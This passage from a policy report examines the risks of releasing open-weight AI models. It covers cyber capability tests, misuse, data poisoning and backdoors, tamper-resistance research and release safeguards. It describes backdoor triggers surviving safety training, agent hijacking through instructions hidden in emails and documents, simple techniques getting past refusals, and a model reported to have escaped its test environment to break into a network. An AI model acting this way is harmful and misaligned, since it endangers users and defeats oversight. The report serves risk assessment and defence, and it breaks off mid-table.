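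Contest organisers also get a lot of work for little money. The $40,000 in prizes for the agent hijacking contest came to about 15 cents per attempt. In the larger 2025 contest, Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 of the thousands of participants, with nearly a third going to the top ten. Some people enter to learn or to find a job, and UK AISI and Gray Swan offered the top ten fast-tracked interviews. Still, the companies whose models were attacked received valuable data. Organisers could pay participants a modest fee for an agreed amount of testing and keep the prizes for exceptional work. A fee would matter most for people testing in languages with fewer speakers, because these testers are hard to replace.

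Finding a fault does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains Inspect Evals, asks users to report faulty tests and upload logs that show the problem, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. It accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. For newer tests, however, the code belongs to outside authors, who may lose interest or change jobs. The register will keep pointing to the old version until someone updates it.

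The same can happen with an open model after a volunteer project such as BigScience ends. A government that pays for a model or a test could require its maintainer to respond to reports for several years, publish a list of known faults and say when support will end. The government would have to pay for that work too, since a maintainer without time or money may not be able to fix anything.

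## What becomes riskier when weights are public

A maintainer who fixes a fault in an open model can publish a new version, but the old one keeps working wherever someone has saved it. This is only a nuisance for most faults, but it is more serious when a model can help someone break into a network or make images of child abuse, because people who want that help will keep whichever version gives it.

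### Controls that end at release

Every request to a closed model passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer has several ways to stop misuse. It can monitor conversations for suspicious patterns, such as one customer probing the networks of many companies. It can add filters, usually smaller models, that block dangerous requests and answers. It can also ban accounts, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

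Anthropic used some of these controls in September 2025, after it noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions had already succeeded, but the company could see the campaign and cut it off by banning the accounts. It also warned the targets.

Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine sends the developer no data, so the developer cannot monitor or filter that person's use, or ban them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent, because people can copy the weights and pass them on. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that training, often easily.

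Later fixes also work less well than they do for ordinary software. Most people want a security update because it protects them. A model version with stronger refusals restricts its users, so a criminal has no reason to switch to it, though honest users may. Developers also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. After the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face in 2024, people kept using and sharing the copies they had.

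Many people use open models through the website of a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban accounts as a closed developer would. The largest models need expensive hardware, which probably keeps some casual misuse on these services. But a criminal can rent processors by the hour, and smaller models are catching up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best systems from a year or less earlier.

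### Marginal risk

The loss of these controls doesn't show how much harm a release will cause, because someone with an open model may only do what they could already have done with a search engine, ordinary hacking tools or an older model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the harm a model adds beyond such existing tools its marginal risk, and proposes six steps for assessing it.

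An analyst can assess how much risk open models add in six steps. The first is to describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how. The next two are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that few earlier studies had completed all six steps.

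They also worked through two examples, judging the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The second judgement has held up well, but the first was made when open models were poor at hacking.

The marginal risk of an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. A fairer comparison is with everything criminals could actually use on the day before the release. They can't use the best closed model freely, because its developer filters requests and bans accounts. An open model that is six months behind can therefore add a great deal of risk, even though its marginal risk may look like zero next to a closed model that can already do everything it can.

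### How well open models can hack

In one of its two tests of hacking ability, UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that required skills such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest normally need someone with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

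UK AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with built-in weaknesses. In one, called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek did worse. In July UK AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, and because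 a model may stall when it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

Open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although each would get less far.

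UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot's announced date for publishing the model's weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack test The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

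One success in ten runs gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%. Even a true rate of 10% would give an attacker an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 runs.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains it and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run programs of its choice on the target, while the most capable models gained it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

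These tests differ from real attacks. Nobody defends The Last Ones or responds to alarms, and its designers made sure that a route through it exists. The institutes also turned off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability. They did not have to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

UK AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer open model is about as good on three of them as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes one as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be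 meaningful, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and its successful runs cost about $42 each. It reached this level even though Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

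Judging marginal risk release by release can miss how much risk accumulates, because each of these open models looks like a modest step from the one before. In June, GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through an undefended network. By November, anyone could download a model that sometimes gets all the way through a defended one.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines results from many tests into a single score, using a method that examiners developed for students. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A statistical program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. If A is a model's ability and D is a task's difficulty, the chance of success is:

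p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A) / 400))

The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds. A lead of 200 points means about 3.2 times the odds:

10^(200 / 400) = √10 ≈ 3.2

Suppose the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model with a 200-point lead has odds of 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance (3.2 / 4.2). The same lead makes less difference on very hard or very easy tasks, raising a 10% chance to about 26% and a 90% chance to about 97%.

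In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored the model at 800 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, a gap close to the one in the worked example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which is 460 points above DeepSeek. With that lead, its odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, so it has a 93% chance on a task where DeepSeek has 50%.

A single score can hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model would solve 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Anyone assessing the risk of cyberattacks should therefore look at the hacking results separately. CAISI produced a separate cyber scale for its later assessment of GLM-5.2.

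### Why estimates of the gap differ

Published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) measured hacking alone for the research group Epoch AI and found a gap of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka (2026) used a general index of ability and put the gap at three months (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

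| Source | Best open model tested | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including hacking | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek V4 being a weaker model than GLM-5.2, which appeared two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a closed model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of one released four months earlier.

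How far behind open models appear depends heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which included some tests that are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot practise for them.

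Open models also seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but it did much worse than the leading closed models at building attacks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, which would have taught it little about hacking. That explanation rests on an unproven accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser.

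Kimi K3.1 Pro allows a more direct comparison. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after a publicly available closed model reached the same general score. In hacking, it matched a closed model from June, about five months earlier. The two figures are measured differently, because Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, while UK AISI also tests models that developers offer to selected customers.

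Finally, an estimate goes out of date daily. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 by 3 December only because no better open model had appeared. It will fall again with the next strong release.

For anyone defending a computer network, the hacking estimates matter most, and most of them fall between four and seven months. UK AISI treats this as time for organisations to fix their weaknesses before criminals have the same abilities without the safeguards. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have warned organisations to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interpreted this warning more pessimistically, as a sign that governments no longer expect to keep these abilities away from criminals.

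### Attacks so far

Tests provide plenty of evidence that open models can hack, but there is very little evidence that they have caused serious damage outside tests. The clearest case of an open model being used in a real attack is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware sent instructions to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, which generated commands for collecting files from the victim's computer.

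The marginal risk in that case was small. The commands were simple enough that the hackers could have written them themselves. They also used Qwen through Hugging Face's service and did not run it privately, so a hosting company could still have blocked them.

More alarming incidents have involved closed or unnamed models. Claude, a closed model, carried out most of the 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes two later cases. In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. The following month, suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. The consultancy doesn't say that either case involved open weights.

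A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, along with several reported hacks, followed the release of GLM-5.3. Some people called it "Black October". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model the security company Irregular had tested. The model completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

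In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers whether these events disprove his earlier view that open models with advanced hacking skills would speed up existing trends without causing a disaster. Lambert, who started the ATOM Project's campaign for American open models, had pointed out that little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He still largely holds his earlier view but is "nervous about it". He doesn't trace any of the October hacks to an open model.

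The public evidence, which includes no confirmed cases, probably understates the role of open models in crime, though nobody knows by how much. The developer of a closed model has records of how criminals used it and can publish what it found, as Anthropic did, but when criminals run an open model on their own machines, there may be no record of which model they used.

### Whether defenders gain too

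The usual reply, which has good evidence behind it, is that the same skills help people find and fix flaws first. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, of which 1,097 were of medium or high severity and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Open weights are particularly useful to defenders who can't send their code to an outside company, and to small software projects that have no arrangement with a closed developer.

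But defenders can also benefit without open weights. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before making similar abilities widely available. Those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The paper reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues still accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

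Finding a flaw also helps a defender only once someone has written a fix and users have installed it. The makers of the Firefox browser sometimes publish a fix in its open code before the update reaches users. An attacker can read the fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who don't have it yet. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given such fixes for six releases of Firefox, produced a working attack for each at a cost of roughly $1,000. One of the attacks could copy files from a person's computer as soon as they visited a malicious web page.

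As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to bring people to the page, so a working attack is only one part of a crime. Browser makers can also respond by delivering updates faster. But the experiment shows how defenders' work can guide attackers, and why the benefits are uneven. A company that updates its computers automatically every day may well be safer overall because of open models, while a hospital that takes months to replace old software gets most of the extra danger and little of the benefit.

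### Biological misuse

No government or research group has publicly linked a biological attack to an open-weight model. The evidence consists of tests of what models will answer and a few experiments on whether the answers help.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. This may be because the tasks had legitimate uses as well as harmful ones.

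A model's answer to a harmful request is dangerous only if it helps someone do something they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

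The experiment used closed models from mid-2025. Open models have since outscored them on general tests, so the result is a reasonable guide to how much an older open model would help a beginner. It is a much weaker guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist, or to what the best open models of late 2026 could add. The marginal risk was small when researchers last measured it carefully, but a biological attack could kill so many people that even a small increase in its likelihood would matter, so a government shouldn't wait for a confirmed case before testing open models in this field.

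### Sexual abuse imagery

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed about two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

The charity cannot always tell which model produced an image or video. But it has warned since 2023 that offenders can download everything they need and work offline, where nobody can detect them. Offenders also fine-tune open image models to produce abuse imagery, including new images of real children who have already been abused. The developer of a closed model could block the request, ban the user and tell the police.

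Judged by Kapoor and colleagues' steps, the marginal risk here is high. Before AI, altering photographs took skill and time, and almost no one could make a convincing video. Existing defences also work badly, because police and technology companies recognise abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which doesn't contain newly generated images. Unlike someone attacking a computer network, the offender doesn't need a powerful model. Image models that are several years old are good enough, and stopping new releases would not remove those already in use.

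Closed services can cause the same harm if their developers don't use the controls they have. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI then restricted the feature, too late for the people in the pictures, but nobody could have restricted an open model in the same way.

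### Hidden faults and poisoned data

Open weights can also harm the people who use them honestly. The simplest danger is that some older file formats for weights can also carry a program, which runs when the user loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code of this kind. Newer formats avoid this problem by storing only numbers, but they don't protect against faults in the numbers themselves.

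A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing will miss it unless the tester happens to use the trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding text that teaches the model to connect the trigger with the behaviour.

In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned text it takes to plant a hidden behavior in a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text was 0.00016% of the training data.

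In one experiment, a few hundred documents were enough to implant a behaviour in a model, however much data it was trained on. If that is always true, one dishonest volunteer could supply them. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be very hard with trillions of tokens. The behaviour in the experiment was harmless, and the researchers don't know whether the result holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

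Community projects are exposed to planted data because they accept contributions from strangers, but closed developers also take much of their text from the open web. An attacker can buy expired web addresses that appear in a public dataset and replace what was there. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections for $60. Attackers can use a published dataset to find which addresses to buy, but other people can also search it for problems. Researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 known images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The non-profit that made the collection withdrew it and released a cleaned version. Outsiders could not have checked a closed developer's data in this way.

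Other hidden faults come from a developer's own choices or from accidents in training. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A ministry that tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code in about 19% of ordinary cases, and in 27% when the software was described as being for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

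Some faults matter only when a model works as an agent. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked, but an automated system that kept devising new attacks was more successful. GLM-5.2 resisted that system for longer than other Chinese open models did, but less well than American closed models. The owner of a hijacked agent is the victim, and has to find and install a fix without help from the developer, who may not know that the copy exists.

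Faults can also spread to the many adapted versions of a popular model, because a backdoor may survive fine-tuning. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and the models kept doing so after ordinary safety training. Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a widely used open-weight language model, but a well-made one would be hard to find. The US government has told CAISI to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in foreign models, according to NIST.

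## What can be done before weights are released

A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the best time to prevent misuse is before release. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, attack its own model to see how much harm the model could do, and hold back the weights while outsiders test the model. A determined attacker can probably get past all these measures, but some of them make the attack slower or more expensive.

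### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long this ignorance lasts when someone tries to undo it. The researchers, mostly from EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the text, but removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

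The filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 specialist terms. In the strictest version, the team discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pre-training. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training, and the team kept about half of them.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or updates of the weights. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

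Filtering hardly changed general ability. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for the strictest filter and 57.9% for the milder one. On questions about biological threats, when the prompt left out the four possible answers, the strictest filter cut the score from 36% to 24%, about the same as guessing. When the prompt included them, the score fell only from 43% to 35%.

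Filtering the training data took less than 1% as many operations as training a model, but it used 2,880 GPU-hours (80 H100 processors for a day and a half), compared with about 15,600 for a training run. A team with a public grant of GPU-hours would therefore use more of it on filtering than the operation count suggests. Much of the filter is a keyword search that runs on ordinary processors, so a team could probably do that part on other machines. A team also needs to filter a dataset only once, however many models it trains.

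In a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A developer that filters this way also removes many documents about ordinary biology.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer, so an attacker could get around the filtering by connecting such a model to a search engine. The researchers reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is weaker when the person wouldn't understand the paper.

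Filtering training data seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour. Models need rare facts to answer questions about virology, but they can learn to be abusive, or to comply with a harmful request, from almost any text. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot had cut hacking data.

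### Later work on filtering

More precise filters discard less harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. A model filtered by removing whole documents did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

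The finer filter also made refusals easier to teach, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might have trouble recognising questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents refused many ordinary requests.

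Every filter depends on someone finding the dangerous text first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training, then deletes that part. In one experiment, this worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the main result of *Deep Ignorance* using that study's own models. The researchers changed the weights in a way that took little compute and left a model's answers the same but affected how quickly it learned from further training. After a short period of fine-tuning, the original filtered model scored 58.5% on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. With the change, the filtered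 model reached 69.3%. The researchers could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it appeared more tamper-resistant than the filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. Their experiment is too small to establish this, because it used three runs per model of 293 steps each, while the original study used 10,000 steps. Even after tampering, the filtered model scored 54% on questions held back from training, below the unfiltered model's 60%.

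Their mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. They build a simple model that contains no information about a set of answers and show that it can learn them in one step. So a developer can't assume that a model will be slow to learn a subject just because it knows nothing about that subject at release.

### Training that resists tampering

Most small teams adapt a model that someone else has pre-trained, so they cannot filter the original data. They can instead add training that aims to make refusals hard to remove or dangerous knowledge hard to recover. Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences, and often report that their own withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

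*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while reducing the model's general ability by no more than a tenth.

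In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three settings, for 72 runs. Every model was more harmful after the attack than at release. On one model, at the strongest setting, all six defences performed almost the same as no defence.

One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model throughout the attack, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. But the developer has to choose a defence before release, while an attacker can study the released model and keep training it. A defence that holds against a fixed amount of fine-tuning may only delay someone who can do more.

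O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining filtering with a defence added after pre-training. Filtering alone could not stop the models from using dangerous text that a user supplied, but the added defence made them less able to do so. However, an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text could defeat every combination the researchers tried.

Starting earlier, during pre-training, may help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data, then used some of them once every 50 steps to train the model away from the subject. This added about 2% to the number of pre-training steps. Their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. General ability fell slightly, but knowledge of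 biology, the closest subject to medicine, fell more.

The model needed 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning instead of 100,000, about twenty times as many, but this is still a small amount of training. By the usual formula, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.1 million tokens takes about half a minute on one H100-class processor. The advantage grew with model size, so it might be more useful in a large model, but the experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters.

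Filtering alone held out for much longer in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can get better at this by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked models factual questions.

Computing power is therefore a weak barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material is a bigger obstacle, because the harmless research data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Producing dangerous biological data would require rarer expertise. Training material for hacking is much easier to get because practice exercises are public.

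### Testing the worst case

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least find out what a tampered model could do, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing only the released version would have shown how often it refused harmful requests, which matters little once someone has removed the refusals.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's training methods on the larger gpt-oss model. First they trained it to comply with harmful requests. It soon refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology with a web browser, and another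 to solve hacking exercises.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused requests. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

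OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in biology or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss would add little to what existing open models could do, and released the weights.

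OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was reasonable given the evidence, which was much better than the evidence behind most open releases. The researchers hadn't retrained the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. But a comparison with existing models doesn't account for risk that builds up over many releases. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. The result applies to one model from 2025, and other open models have improved greatly since then.

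The test also gave a disappointing result for mild filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Removing half of the material on a subject may still leave enough for a model to learn it.

Most public projects could not afford a full test of this kind. At about $4 per GPU-hour, close to the British price of £3, the imagined attacker's $1 million would buy 250,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole UK Builder Fund. A simpler test costs far less. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly £100 at the British price. They ran the attacks on Isambard, a public computing cluster. Hossain and colleagues have also published their testing software, which runs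 a chosen set of attacks with a single script.

### Holding back the weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking ability grew faster than expected during post-training. A developer that filters its pre-training data therefore still has to check which abilities post-training adds.

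*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that "vetted security partners" carried out the review. That description doesn't show how independent the partners were or whether they could have stopped the release, and it is unclear what the review changed. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

Any improvement to the safeguards was probably modest, since Anthropic's employees later got past them most of the time with simple techniques. CAISI's July assessment can't show how much they improved because it covers GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software.

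Delaying a release can help if others use the time to prepare. Software makers could use early access to the model to find and fix flaws, and governments could warn hospitals and power companies. But a two-week delay is short when some organisations take months to install updates.

A review is more convincing when a named public body conducts it. When UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3, for example, outsiders could compare the developer's account with an independent one. But a review before release has limited value if the developer has already decided to publish the weights regardless of the findings.

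### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern gaps in the measures above. Researchers don't know how well filtering works across languages, or when a model can infer dangerous information from harmless text. They have no agreed set of attacks for estimating the worst case. Most tests cover fine-tuning, but other changes, such as merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision, can also weaken safeguards. It isn't clear that developers can make models resistant enough to tampering to be a real obstacle.

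Some proposals would keep a release partly closed for a while. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest. The two parts would have to communicate for every answer, which would slow the model, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a useful language model has.

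A developer could also put a hidden mark in the weights before release to help investigators recognise adapted copies and trace harmful versions to their source. The mark wouldn't stop anyone from using a harmful version. Ordinary fine-tuning or reducing the precision of the weights can make current marks undetectable.

Developers report using few of these measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released between January and October 2025. For six models, they found mentions of filtering or selecting data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with a tampering test. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Some developers may have taken precautions without documenting them, and practice has changed since, as GLM-5.3's delay shows. But a company gains little from expensive safeguards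 that users can remove, so public money may be needed for research on better ones.

### What small teams and their funders can do

A small team can afford more of these measures than one might expect, mainly because other researchers have published their tools:

| Measure | Cost in a published case | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pre-training data | 2,880 GPU-hours, or about £8,600 | Teams that pre-train a model |
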